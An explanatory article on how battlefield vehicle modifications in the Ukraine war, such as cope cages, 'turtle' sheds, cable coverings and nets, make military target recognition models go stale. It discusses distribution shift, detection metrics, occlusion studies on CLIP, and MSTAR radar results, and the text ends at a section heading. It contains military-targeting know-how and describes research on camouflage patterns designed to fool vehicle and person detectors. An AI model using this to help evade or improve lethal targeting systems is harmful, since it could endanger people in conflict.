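# How changes in enemy equipment and tactics make military target recognition models obsolete

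## What recognition models learn and how they go stale

Military target recognition models are trained programs that find objects in sensor data and assign each one to a class, such as tank or truck. A model that learned from pictures of bare tanks can miss a tank whose crew has welded a metal shed over it. The shed hides the turret and most of the hull, so from the air the vehicle looks more like a small barn than like the tanks in the training pictures.

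An object's signature is what a sensor records of it (its shape, texture, heat, radar return, sound or motion). Signatures change throughout a long war as soldiers bolt on armour, hang nets, bring in new vehicles and change how they move, mostly to survive drones and shells. This signature drift changes the pictures the model receives but not the model itself, which still gives the same output for the same picture. A model is stale once drift lowers its performance below what its users require.

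### From labelled images to an alarm

Training starts with people drawing boxes around vehicles in images and labelling what each vehicle is. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a survey by the Washington research institute CSIS based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, reports that no commercial product could classify Russian equipment in drone footage in 2022. The Avengers, a volunteer group that later became a team within the defence ministry, therefore built their own data set. Volunteers and private firms helped label the images, and the team wrote rules to keep the labelling consistent, covering factors such as image resolution and season.

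The program then works through the labelled images in small batches. It draws boxes around objects in each image and assigns each box a class, and a formula called the loss function combines the errors in location and class into one number. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the program's internal weights slightly to lower that number, and the cycle repeats. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, ran about 64,800 such cycles to teach a detector 15 classes of military vehicle. The team, most of it at the Dutch research organisation TNO, had only 360 training photographs, 24 per class. It could work with so few because the detector, GroundingDINO, had already been trained on large general image collections.

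A recognition model learns to identify tanks without anyone writing a rule that a tank has tracks and a gun. Its weights come to respond to edges and textures, then to combinations of these that tend to occur on tanks. Engineers call these patterns learned features. The features have no names, and a developer can't tell from the weights which ones the model depends on.

In use, the model proposes many boxes in each new image and gives each one a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The software discards every box that scores below a threshold the developer sets. With a lower threshold, the model finds more targets but also raises more false alarms. Stein and colleagues, for instance, used a threshold of 0.35 when they had a detector draw boxes on computer-edited pictures, and then corrected its false and missing boxes by eye.

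Developers choose the threshold using old data, in which tanks may score 0.8 and barns 0.1. If a shed built over a tank lowers its score to 0.3, a model with a threshold of 0.5 shows the user an empty field and doesn't flag a possible tank. The score also measures how well the picture fits the learned patterns, not the chance that the model is right, so a wrong label can get a high score.

### Cues that merely accompany the target

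Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error on the training images, using any visual cue that helps. If nearly every tank in those images is dark green, stands on a road and has a white letter on its side, the model may come to rely on the colour, road and letter as much as on the gun. Stein and colleagues use the term "visual shortcuts" for cues that predict the class in the training data but fail in other conditions. The silhouette is harder to classify as a shortcut because a person would also consider it part of what a tank looks like, but it became less reliable when crews started building structures over their tanks.

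A model that relies on a shortcut can still score well if the test images come from the same footage as the training images. The Avengers therefore keep a separate validation set. CSIS reports that, for a given Russian tank, the set includes images of it in other colours, camouflaged, hidden in bushes and under anti-drone nets. This is sensible, but the set can only cover changes that somebody has already seen and photographed.

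The same team trained its first models on footage from fixed cameras along major roads, while Russian columns were driving across northern Ukraine. When the Russian forces withdrew from the north, vehicles stopped moving freely past the cameras in most areas, and both the footage and the models lost much of their use. This would have happened even if the vehicles' appearance had not changed. The team then switched to drone video, which had different angles, resolutions and object sizes.

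### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians classify such changes using x for what the sensor records and y for the correct class. P(x) is how often each kind of picture occurs, P(y) is how common each class is, and P(y|x) is the probability that picture x shows class y. Training gives the model an estimate of P(y|x) that holds for the pictures and class proportions in the training data.

In an appearance shift, the same class of object starts to look different. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. The tank under the shed is the standard example. An informed person would still label the picture "tank", but the training set held few or no pictures like it, so the model has to extrapolate.

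A mix shift (label shift, in statistics) leaves the look of each class alone and changes the proportions. P(y) moves while P(x|y), the range of pictures that each class produces, stays put. The effect is easy to underrate, so here is a made-up case. Suppose a certain blurred shape comes from 30 percent of tanks and from 10 percent of trucks, and the training data contained equal numbers of both. Bayes' rule then gives

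P(tank | shape) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.75.

Now the army opposite keeps its tanks back and sends trucks, so that tanks make up a tenth of the vehicles on view:

P(tank | shape) = (0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.25.

If trucks become more common relative to tanks, an ambiguous vehicle can go from probably being a tank to probably being a truck, even though both types look the same as before. A model trained on the old proportions still classifies it as a tank.

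A new class is a kind of object that was absent from the training data, so P(y) for it was zero then but is now above zero. According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces attacked near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024 with dozens of ground robots and small drones and no infantry. A Russian model with classes from 2022 would have had no label for a tracked robot with a machine gun. An ordinary detector can only misclassify such an object as one of its existing classes or miss it by treating it as background.

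These categories overlap in some cases. Before crews built sheds on tanks, a boxy metal structure in a field was almost always a farm building. Now it is sometimes a tank, so P(y|x) has changed for those pictures as well. The categories are still useful because they require different fixes. If developers know the new proportions, they can correct for a mix shift by reweighting the scores, without new images. An appearance shift normally requires new or simulated images, and a new class requires both new images and a new label.

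### Counting the errors

Four measures are common in the literature, and some can rise while others fall. For example, a model might examine 1,000 objects, of which 100 are tanks and 900 are other things such as trucks, barns and hay bales. It raises 90 alarms, 72 on tanks and 18 on other objects.

Recall is the share of real targets that the model finds, here 72 of 100. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real targets, here 72 of 90. The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it marks as targets, here 18 of 900. The table compares these invented figures with those after two changes, one in which crews add sheds and one in which tanks become rare.

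| Situation | Tanks | Other objects | Tanks found | False alarms | Recall | Precision | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in testing | 100 | 900 | 72 | 18 | 72% | 80% | 2% |
| Crews add sheds | 100 | 900 | 45 | 18 | 45% | 71% | 2% |
| Tanks become rare | 100 | 9,900 | 72 | 198 | 72% | 27% | 2% |

Sheds reduce recall but barely change precision. When tanks become rare, recall stays the same, but almost three in four alarms are false. The false alarm rate is 2 percent throughout.

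Published false positive rates often lack a stated denominator. CSIS gives a rate of 1.6 percent for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of acoustic sensors that detects drones and missiles. If 1.6 percent of alarms are false, precision is 98.4 percent, but if 1.6 percent of all the cars, birds and voices within range set off an alarm, most alarms could be false. For image detectors, a photograph has no fixed number of patches without a tank, so developers often count false alarms per image or per hour instead.

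Researchers mostly report mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that combines finding an object, placing it and naming it correctly. They rank all the alarms for one class by confidence, then work down the list and record the precision, the share of alarms so far that are right, each time the model finds another real target. If there are two tanks and the ranked alarms are right, wrong, right, precision is 1 at the first tank and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is about 0.83, or 83. The mAP is the mean of these averages over all classes.

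An alarm counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box well enough. The usual measure divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. A box of the correct size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width scores 0.5. Stein and colleagues averaged their results over overlap requirements from 0.50 to 0.95, so a poorly placed box can lower the score even when its label is correct. mAP also averages over confidence thresholds, whereas a fielded model runs at one. A drop in mAP therefore shows that a model has got worse, but not how many tanks a unit at the front would miss.

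### Drift and deception

A crew that welds a shed over its tank wants to keep drones away from the armour, and if a recognition model then fails, that is a side effect. Deception aimed at the classifier is intended to make the model fail. Its designer runs candidate patterns through a detector, sees which ones lower the confidence score and refines those. If the model is retrained, the designer can test patterns against the new version, while the tank crew has no reason to respond to it.

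Camouflage and decoys can fool both people and software, so their use is little evidence of which one an army meant to fool. A net, for example, hides a vehicle from both a pilot and software. CSIS reports that both armies use inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and advanced camouflage, and that these confuse both algorithms and human operators.

Researchers are also making patterns designed to fool recognition models look more ordinary. Many earlier designs were conspicuous, or needed colours that are hard to reproduce in pigments and textiles. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) instead builds its patterns from cells in a restricted palette, close to existing camouflage practice. The tests covered clothing on human figures and measured whether a pattern that fools one version of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, also fools others, using four versions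 in all. This matters because an enemy will seldom have a copy of the exact model it wants to defeat. For vehicles, *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) alters photographs so that a car resembles nearby grass, trees or buildings but keeps its shape. An observer in the field would probably take either kind of pattern for normal camouflage.

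A model's failure on a covered vehicle is weak evidence that the cover was meant to defeat the model. Stronger evidence would be an order, a purchase record, a captured test rig, or a pattern that lowers detector scores but doesn't hide the vehicle from people or protect it from weapons. Without such evidence, it is safer to treat the failure as drift, since soldiers under drone attack have many other reasons to cover their vehicles.

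### Which systems are exposed

CSIS describes automatic target recognition as a three-step process in which the system detects something of interest, classifies it and then tracks it. Changes in enemy equipment and tactics degrade detection and classification, because those steps depend on what targets looked like in the past. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes the Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman, who describes drone AI as software that compares camera images with examples uploaded beforehand. A neural network learns patterns from its training examples rather than comparing each new image with them, but Hetman is right that recognition depends on examples collected earlier.

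ZIR, a Ukrainian kit about the size of a bar of soap, belongs to the exposed group. Its model learned from open-source data and searches for infantry, cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, air defence systems, armoured vehicles and tanks. CSIS gives its detection range as 1 km. These are coarse classes, distinguished by large differences in size and outline. Fine-grained recognition, such as telling a T-72 from a T-90, depends on small details of the turret and hull, which a net or a few branches can hide even when the vehicle as a whole is in plain view.

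Stein and colleagues tested a detector that scored 86.6 mAP on photographs of uncovered vehicles and 56.8 on the same seven classes under real camouflage. Six of the seven classes share a barrel, turret, hull and tracks. The pictures were mostly ground-level close-ups in which the vehicle remained clearly visible, and the team concludes that the detector mainly had trouble identifying the vehicles, not finding them. That is plausible given the pictures, but mAP combines both kinds of error, so the scores alone can't confirm it. If it is right, the 30-point loss is a poor guide to how a model that only distinguishes tanks from trucks would do on the same vehicles, or how any model would do on images taken from a kilometre up, where finding the vehicle is much of the problem.

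Lock-on tracking is less exposed to these changes. A person selects a patch of the image, and the software follows it from frame to frame without needing to identify the object. With VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems in Ukraine according to the manufacturers CSIS interviewed, the pilot finds the target, confirms it by eye and switches on the lock, and the drone flies the last stretch alone. The tracker compares the target with how it looked a fraction of a second earlier, so a shed added last month makes little difference. An odd shape could still, in principle, disrupt the neural network in a module from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, which redraws the target's boundary during the approach.

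Trackers also fail for reasons other than drift, so not every miss at the front should be attributed to it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. It also cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who said in May 2025 that drones still had trouble homing in on moving targets and that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. CSIS reports an average recognition range of 1 km in combat, based on its own interviews. Different cameras may explain part of the gap. Both figures come from people in the industry rather than published tests.

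### What was in use in 2025 and 2026

In 2024 Ukraine began to buy 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones of all kinds it built that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had yet used AI drones at scale, and that drones with machine vision mostly locked on to an image that an operator had chosen.

By then, recognition models were used more for sorting video than on weapons. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, from autumn 2025, quotes Ukraine's deputy defence minister Yuriy Myronenko as saying that more than 50,000 video streams came from the front each month, and that AI helped identify targets in them and place them on a map. CSIS found that people still did most of the classifying and logging, while software ranked the live feeds and put those showing apparently empty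 ground lower on the list. If the ranking model has gone stale and misses covered tanks in a field, it may rank that feed low too, and the person who makes the final decision may never see it.

By August 2026 many drones had lock-on, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment. He said every system then deployed still had a human very much in the loop. UNIAN's *Украинские БПЛА научились поражать цель, даже когда РФ глушит связь с оператором* quotes him in its summary of a Business Insider report. Focus' *Тотальная война дронов* reports that the defence ministry that month counted more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use and aimed to equip every frontline drone with such functions. Operators still made the final choice of target, though the ministry also spoke of trusting algorithms with tasks up to autonomous engagement.

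The evidence for reported exceptions is thinner. In May 2025, a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert described a Russian swarm drone that detects, classifies and selects targets with no operator to approve the strike. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in test groups. On the Ukrainian side, *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (Шподарева, 2026) relays a New Scientist report that fully autonomous drones may have killed soldiers in a trial about two years earlier. The only source for this account is one developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) reports that such technology has not come into wide use.

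Whether a gun turret is allowed to fire automatically depends on what its model has to tell apart. The BBC reports that the Ukrainian firm DevDroid makes machine guns that detect and track people automatically but leaves automatic fire switched off, because soldiers on both sides may wear the same uniform and the model could fail to distinguish them. Таралеж's *Украйна сваля руски дронове с картечници, управлявани от изкуствен интелект*, which passes on an AFP report from October 2026, describes AI-run turrets that Ukraine uses against Russian jet drones near Kyiv without a human gunner. These turrets have a range of little more than a kilometre and need favourable conditions.

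American companies have supplied both aircraft and data. Skydio had shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine by the time of the CSIS survey, and its newer X10D carries detection software for ordinary and thermal images. In June 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reported that Enabled Intelligence would use 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war to train AI drones. According to Сизов, the footage is already labelled and should help defence contractors build target recognition, and the company's head, Peter Kant, stresses that it is real, not simulated. For training a recognition model, the recording dates matter as much as the number of hours, because footage from before crews began welding sheds over their tanks contains no examples of tanks with sheds.

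## Cages, sheds and other structures added to vehicles

The sheds on Russian tanks followed almost three years of smaller additions. The first was a metal screen on posts above the turret, which Russians and Ukrainians call a mangal (a barbecue) and English-speaking observers call a cope cage. Accounts of the war often date the first screens to late 2021, and Vice's *Cope Cages on Busted Tanks Are a Symbol of Russia’s Military Failures* gives November, when a video showed a T-80 struggling through mud under a slatted metal roof.

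The screens are several months older than that. Atlas News reproduces a post of 11 July 2021 about T-72B3 tanks in Crimea with improvised slats on their turrets. Defense Mirror's *New Top Attack Protection for Russian Tanks Revealed at Army 2023* (2023) dates the first photographs to the same month. The defence publisher Janes (2022) reported in January that screens had been appearing on T-72B3s since summer 2021. It described two designs, a single flat screen and a sturdier cage with a tapered front.

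### From roof screens to sheds, 2021 to 2026

Janes interpreted the screens as a defence against weapons that strike the turret roof, such as the American Javelin missile or a guided missile from a drone. A warhead that hits the screen should explode before it reaches the roof. The War Zone's *Russian Tank With ‘Cope Cage’ Covered In Explosive Reactive Armor Emerges* singles out the Turkish TB2 drone, which saw combat in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 and later with Ukrainian forces. The War Zone's *Russian T-80 Tank With Improvised Anti-Drone Armor Reportedly Appears In Crimea* mentions other Russian tanks with metal screens around the hull and on the rear of the turret.

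The design then changed in response to small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target through an onboard camera. According to Kyiv Post, Russian tanks and personnel carriers began carrying cages to stop these drones in mid-2023. This date is consistent with the 2021 photographs, because the earlier screens were meant for a different threat. The new cages started as crude grilles over the turret and other weak points and grew until they covered most of the vehicle. Factories were reportedly also fitting grilles to new vehicles.

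By August 2023 Russia was marketing the screens abroad. The War Zone's *‘Cope Cages’ Go Mainstream At Russia’s Arms Bazaar* (2023) describes them as a more regular accessory at the Army-2023 exhibition outside Moscow. Defense Mirror reported a new version there for the T-80 and T-90, with two steel plates bolted on top of a cage and mesh around it. It also reported that earlier cages had caused widespread radio trouble in tank units. The crew of at least one T-72B3 had laid bricks of explosive reactive armour, which blast outwards against an incoming warhead, on top of the screen.

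Other armies copied the idea. The Week's *Is the US copying Russian military technology* (2025) names Ukraine and Israel among them. Ukraine had a cage on a British-made Challenger 2 tank by August 2023, and Israel had roof screens on Merkava tanks by mid-October, days after the Gaza war began. Caged Indian T-90s appeared the same month, and caged Chinese combat vehicles in March 2024. Britain announced cage trials on its own Challenger 2s in January 2025, and Japan showed Type 90 and Type 10 tanks with cages that May.

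The sheds date from early April 2024, when Russian forces attacked near Krasnohorivka in eastern Ukraine with a tank under a steel roof and walls. Crews built these "turtle tanks" from T-62s, T-72s and T-80s, and some of the tanks also carried drone jammers or rollers to set off mines. According to Kyiv Post, Russian troops added the sheds because they no longer trusted their grilles to stop FPV drones.

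Later coverings use many thin cables or rods instead of sheets. CUAS Hub's *Russia Deploys Steel Hedgehog Tanks Against Ukrainian FPVs* describes T-72B3s and T-80BVMs in a frame wrapped with several layers of steel cable, which also covers parts of the suspension. This covering's place in the sequence is less certain than that of the sheds. Between November 2025 and early 2026, Russia also began fitting some vehicles with *oduvanchik* (dandelion), a covering of branching glass-fibre rods.

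Every purpose given for these structures is protection from weapons, such as missiles, drones and anti-tank grenades. None of the accounts mentions recognition software.

It is hard to say how long a new structure takes to become common. Many of the tanks that Russia massed for the invasion of February 2022 had roof screens, about seven months after the first photographs of them, but the screens became a regular accessory only about 25 months after those photographs. The accounts don't include the share of tanks that had a screen at either date. A developer would need that share to estimate how far a model's recall had fallen, because a screen changes the signature of only the tank that carries it. For sheds and cable coverings, there isn't even a rough date for when they became common.

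### What each structure does to an image

The effects described here are inferred from geometry and the behaviour of light and heat, not from measurements on caged vehicles. A flat roof screen changes a tank's appearance most from overhead, where a rectangle replaces the rounded turret and its hatches, though the barrel still sticks out in front and the hull is visible around the screen. From ground level, the turret is as visible as before, with a thin roof above it. The screen also adds a raised patch to the tank's shadow. In a thermal image, the rear changes little because the screen leaves the engine deck uncovered. When a crew covers the screen with explosive bricks, the brick texture previously seen on the turret and hull also appears on a flat panel above them.

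A cage around the whole vehicle makes its outline larger and squarer. Close up, the wires add edges that cross those of the turret. From far away, a wire is narrower than a pixel, so the camera averages it with whatever is behind it, and the turret loses contrast even though no wire is visible. This usually happens at a shorter distance in thermal cameras because their sensors tend to have fewer pixels.

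A shed hides the turret from most angles, leaving a box with a barrel at the front and perhaps some track at the bottom. Its shadow has straight edges, like a small building's. Sheet steel also blocks infrared, so a thermal camera records the temperature of the sheet rather than the engine deck beneath it. The sheet may be cool at dawn and hot after an afternoon in the sun. Exhaust gas and warm tracks can still show up in the thermal image.

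Cable and rods give the vehicle a ragged outline. If the covering reaches the suspension, it also hides the road wheels and track, which are among the few recognisable tank parts that a shed may leave visible. Glass fibre reflects radar much more weakly than steel, so glass fibre rods should change the vehicle's appearance more in a photograph than in a radar image.

The importance of a hidden part depends on how much the model relied on it. Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, derive a simple rule for this from a toy classifier that chooses between two classes:

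weight of a feature for class k ∝ (average presence in class k) − (average presence in the other class)

Training gives the most weight to the features that best distinguish a class, and many of a tank's distinguishing features are on top, where crews build cages and sheds. Suppose a turret is visible in 90 percent of the pictures of tanks and 10 percent of the pictures of personnel carriers, while tracks are visible in 95 and 85 percent. If the weights are proportional to the differences, 0.8 and 0.1, a shed that hides the turret but not the tracks removes eight ninths of the evidence for "tank", even though one of the two features is still visible.

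A real network combines its features in more complicated ways, so Mital's team, from the Alan Turing Institute and a US Army laboratory, also measured which parts of a vehicle a detector relied on. Their software covers random patches of the vehicle's image and records how the score for a class changes. It repeats this with 1,000 different masks to map the parts that affect the score. The team applied it to a YOLOv8 detector trained on night-time infrared video of eight vehicle types at ranges of 1 to 2 km. The test vehicles faced directions that were missing from the real training footage. Adding computer-generated images to the training data raised mAP from about 90 to 94.6, where a correct detection required an overlap of only 0.50 between boxes. Using the maps to edit the 3D vehicle models that produced those images raised it to 96.1. The team did not add cages to its 3D models, though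 the method would allow it.

### The TNO occlusion tests

*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues at TNO, 2025) measures how accurately CLIP classifies military vehicles in photographs partly covered by artificial masks. The study did not test cages, sheds or nets, so applying its results to them is an inference.

CLIP is a family of models trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions. To classify a vehicle, the software compares its picture with the written name of each class and picks the closest match. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no labelled vehicle pictures. The test set covered 18 classes, including the T-62, T-72, T-90, Leopard 2 and M1A2 tanks, several personnel carriers and self-propelled guns, and a military truck. The team collected about 50 public photographs per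 class and used 16 for training, 4 for validation and the remaining 30 or so for testing, about 540 test photographs in all.

The software then covered each test photograph in steps of 5 percent, from 0 to 100 percent of the image, with one of five grey masks:

- "slide", a single block that advances from the left edge;
- "bars", six evenly spaced vertical bars that grow wider;
- "grid", randomly chosen cells of a 10-by-10 grid;
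- "rain", near-vertical streaks;
- "snow", dots one to three pixels across.

To compare whole curves with a single number, the team used the normalised area under the curve (NAUC). With A₀ for the accuracy on clean pictures and Aᵢ for the accuracy at step i, it is

NAUC = (1 / A₀) × (1 / 20) × Σ (Aᵢ + Aᵢ₊₁) / 2, summed from i = 0 to 19.

The score is the average accuracy over all levels of cover, divided by the clean accuracy, A₀. A model whose accuracy never fell would score 1, and one whose accuracy fell in a straight line to zero would score 0.5. No real model can reach 1, because at 100 percent cover the picture is plain grey and the model can only guess. The published formula adds one more term than it divides by, which would put the unaffected model slightly above 1. The version here matches the paper's description.

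The main comparison used a model with 320 million parameters, or internal weights, from PE-Core, a recent CLIP family. It classified 81.0% of the clean pictures correctly. Its average NAUC was 61.3% for the dispersed masks and 78.9% for the contiguous ones. The difference was largest under heavy cover. At around 80% cover, accuracy was 21.6 points lower than on clean pictures behind bars (about 59%) and 60.2 points lower behind rain (about 21%).

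The size of the gap depends partly on how the grid mask is classified. The paper introduces it as dispersed but counts it as contiguous in the results. Moving it to the dispersed group would change the averages to 66.4% and 80.0%, narrowing the gap from 17.6 points to 13.5 without changing the order.

The reason seems to be that scattered masks, such as thin streaks, damage every part of the picture a little. A wide bar covering the same total area leaves some parts of the vehicle intact, like the turret or a row of wheels, and the model can identify the vehicle from those. Van Woerden and colleagues also drew heat maps of the image regions that most influenced one model's answers. Those regions stayed on the visible part of the vehicle with the slide mask. With the rain mask, some had moved to the background at 20 percent cover, and most had at 70 percent.

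Older network designs suffered more from scattered masks. The team compared a convolutional network, which first processes small neighbouring areas and then combines them, with a vision transformer, which relates all parts of the image from the first layers. Both identified 34.8% of clean pictures correctly. Under snow, the convolutional network had an NAUC of 38.2% and the transformer 60.0%, while under the slide mask their scores were within three points. Many small detectors for drones are convolutional, so the difference matters outside the CLIP family, though the team did not test any detectors.

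Larger models did better on average. Between the smallest and largest PE-Core models, of 90 million and 1.88 billion parameters, average NAUC over all five masks rose from 56.0% to 76.6%. In the CLIPA family, it rose from 65.1% to 72.0% between 304 million and 1.85 billion parameters. Some of the gain may come from picture resolution, because the largest models also took in more detailed pictures (448 pixels across against 224 in PE-Core). Under the slide mask, the CLIPA score went from 76.0% to 75.3%, a difference too small to count as a change given a few hundred test pictures and a single run of each test. A model of nearly two billion parameters is also hard to fit on a small drone.

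### What fine-tuning did

A developer with some labelled pictures would normally train the model further on them. According to the study's abstract, training only the last layer of a CLIPA model raised its clean accuracy from 55.6% to 88.0% and cut its snow NAUC from 54.0% to 36.0%. The 88.0% is probably a slip, because the results table and the text both give 84.0%, which matches the 28.4-point gain reported in the text.

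NAUC is a share of clean accuracy, which had risen by half in the trained model, so the fall in NAUC does not necessarily mean that the model had become much worse at recognizing targets through snow. Multiplying NAUC by clean accuracy gives the average accuracy over all levels of cover.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Snow NAUC | Average accuracy, snow | Slide NAUC | Average accuracy, slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
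| None (zero-shot) | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30.0% | 76.0% | 42.3% |
| Last layer only | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30.2% | 73.9% | 62.1% |
| Whole model | 93.3% | 44.5% | 41.5% | 75.4% | 70.3% |

The model with a retrained last layer did as well as the untrained one when averaged over all levels of snow. Its accuracy was higher on clean pictures but fell faster, and at 30% snow it named 43.1% of vehicles correctly, against 49.1% for the untrained model. The model trained in full matched or beat the untrained one at every level of snow, even though its NAUC was lower. Van Woerden and colleagues acknowledge that the normalisation accounts for part of the drop.

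Scores on clean pictures can mislead someone choosing a model. Retraining the last layer raises the score on clean pictures by 28 points, but at 30 percent snow the retrained model does worse than one with no training at all. A test set without hidden vehicles would not reveal this.

### From grey masks to cages

If the pattern carries over, mesh, cable and rods should impair recognition more than a solid plate that hides the same amount of the vehicle. In practice, a shed could still impair it more than a cage because it hides much more of the vehicle.

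The percentages of cover in the study refer to the whole image, not the vehicle. If a tank fills 40 percent of a photograph and a shed hides all of it, that counts as 40 percent cover, even though none of the tank is visible. A slide mask of 40 percent would usually leave part of the vehicle in view. The accuracy measured at a given percentage of cover therefore can't be used to predict accuracy on a vehicle with that percentage of its surface hidden by a cage.

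Another limitation of grey masks is that they only remove information, whereas a shed also adds misleading information by making the vehicle look like a farm building. A model might recognise a tank with its turret masked but misclassify it when a shed covers the turret. This suggests that the masks understate the effect of a shed, perhaps by a lot.

Other features of the test may have made it too hard. The model had to choose among 18 specific vehicles, including three Soviet-designed tanks that differ only in small details. A drone that only has to tell tanks from trucks could manage with less detail. The streaks and dots were also opaque and at least a pixel wide, while mesh seen from several hundred metres away may only dim the vehicle behind it.

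Every photograph contained a vehicle, which CLIP had to name but not find. The results therefore don't show whether a model would classify a caged tank as background or mistake a real barn for a vehicle.

The team recommends training with masks that imitate real obstructions, such as grids and streaks, which would take little work to try for cages. Random masks teach a model to recognize a tank when only part of it is visible, but the model needs pictures of tanks enclosed in steel boxes to learn that those are tanks too.

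### Older evidence from radar

Radar researchers faced a milder version of the same problem in the 1990s. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from echoes that an aircraft collects along its flight path. The brightest points in the image come mostly from corners and flat plates, so bolting a metal object to a tank can add or remove bright points.

The US programme MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) collected radar images of military vehicles from all directions, and researchers still use the images. Its planners separated standard conditions, in which test images resemble the training images, from "extended operating conditions", which include other viewing angles, partly hidden vehicles and tanks with different equipment. In *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) pointed out that a method that compares new images with measured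 examples can handle only the situations in its reference collection. They saw an advantage in software that predicts a vehicle's radar image from an adjustable model, because it needs no retraining when the situation changes.

*The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) reports an early test that shows how ordinary equipment can affect recognition, using MSTAR radar images from the autumn of 1995. The classifier averaged the images of each vehicle into 72 templates, one for every five degrees of direction. It identified a new vehicle by the closest template or called it unknown. The T-72 templates came from a single tank. The team then tested two other T-72s, one with fuel drums on the rear and one without the side skirts fitted to the original tank.

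At a resolution of 0.3 m, the classifier recognised the tank without skirts in 247 of 251 images, or 98 percent, about the same as for new infantry vehicles that differed only slightly from the training examples. It recognised the tank with fuel drums in 216 of 255 images, or 85 percent. It labelled the other 39 images unknown rather than as another vehicle, so an analyst could still have looked at them.

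Coarser images made both tanks harder to identify. At 1.0 m resolution, the classifier recognised 94 of the 255 images with drums and 127 of the 251 without skirts, and most of its errors were now misidentifications. Sharpening the 0.3 m images with software raised the number recognised for the tank with drums to 232 of 255. Two tanks are a small sample, and they may have differed from the first one in ways unrelated to drums or skirts. Worrell, Parker and Bryant also report that radar images of some vehicles of the same type differed greatly, which made recognition difficult, and that templates combining several signatures helped.

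Modern networks appear to have almost solved this problem. In *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on one T-72 and three other vehicles, then tested them on five T-72s with different attachments, such as fuel containers. A second test used other production versions of the T-72 and of the BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of their networks, and includes additional results for two of them with the background removed from the images.

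| Network | Standard test | Different attachments | Different versions | Different grassland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 98.1 | 96.7 | 96.3 | 69.1 |
| A-ConvNet, background removed | 94.9 | 91.4 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
| ECCNet | 98.7 | 97.3 | 93.6 | 76.9 |
| ECCNet, background removed | 96.7 | 90.8 | 88.6 | 83.4 |
| HDANet | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 94.8 |

With the background left in, different attachments lowered each network's accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points. *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) reports a similar accuracy of 98.36% for another network on such variants. On these figures, a few drums and skirts hardly affect accuracy, and one might expect a cage to have little effect too.

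The last column gives reason to doubt the results for tanks with different attachments. In a test with only three classes, A-ConvNet scored 69.1 percent when the vehicles were moved to other grassland. The vehicle types were the same, so the network must have been using the ground around them, or its effect on their outlines. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, warn that the backgrounds in MSTAR are so closely tied to the vehicle types that a program can score well on images with the vehicle cut out. The tests with different attachments used the same terrain for training and testing, so a network could have recognised some of the altered tanks by the grass around them.

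Removing the background mostly supports this. The loss from different attachments grew from 1.4 points to 3.5 for A-ConvNet and from 1.4 to 5.9 for ECCNet. The loss from different versions grew for ECCNet but not for A-ConvNet. The software that removed the grass also removed the radar shadow, which carries information about a vehicle's shape, and the results varied by a point or two between runs. Even so, a network that has to rely on the tank itself would probably lose more than a point or two.

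The test with different attachments was also easier because the network had to choose among only four classes (the T-72, the BMP-2, a scout car and a wheeled personnel carrier). The standard test has ten, including the T-62, the vehicle most likely to be mistaken for a T-72. The difference between the two scores therefore reflects both the harm from the attachments and the benefit of having fewer classes. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf count more than 33 kinds of extended test in the literature, which makes it hard to compare results between papers.

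MSTAR can show that a network tolerates the equipment that tanks carried in the 1990s, on flat grass and at high resolution, but it includes no structure that encloses the turret. The MSTAR radar's waves are about 3 cm long, and steel mesh with much smaller openings reflects them almost as a solid sheet does. Fuel drums leave most of a tank's corners and plates exposed to the radar, while a steel shed would screen many of them and add large walls, whose right angles with the ground can return a strong echo. A few drums caused Novak's classifier to fail on 15 percent of images. That result may be a better warning about sheds than the newer networks' scores, but it comes from one tank and a method that few developers would use today.

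## Paint, nets and foliage

Crews also change how a vehicle looks by repainting it for the season, tying branches to it, hanging a net over it or fitting a cover that hides its heat. Armies did most of this to hide from people long before recognition models existed, and the same measures can make a model less accurate.

### How a covering changes the picture

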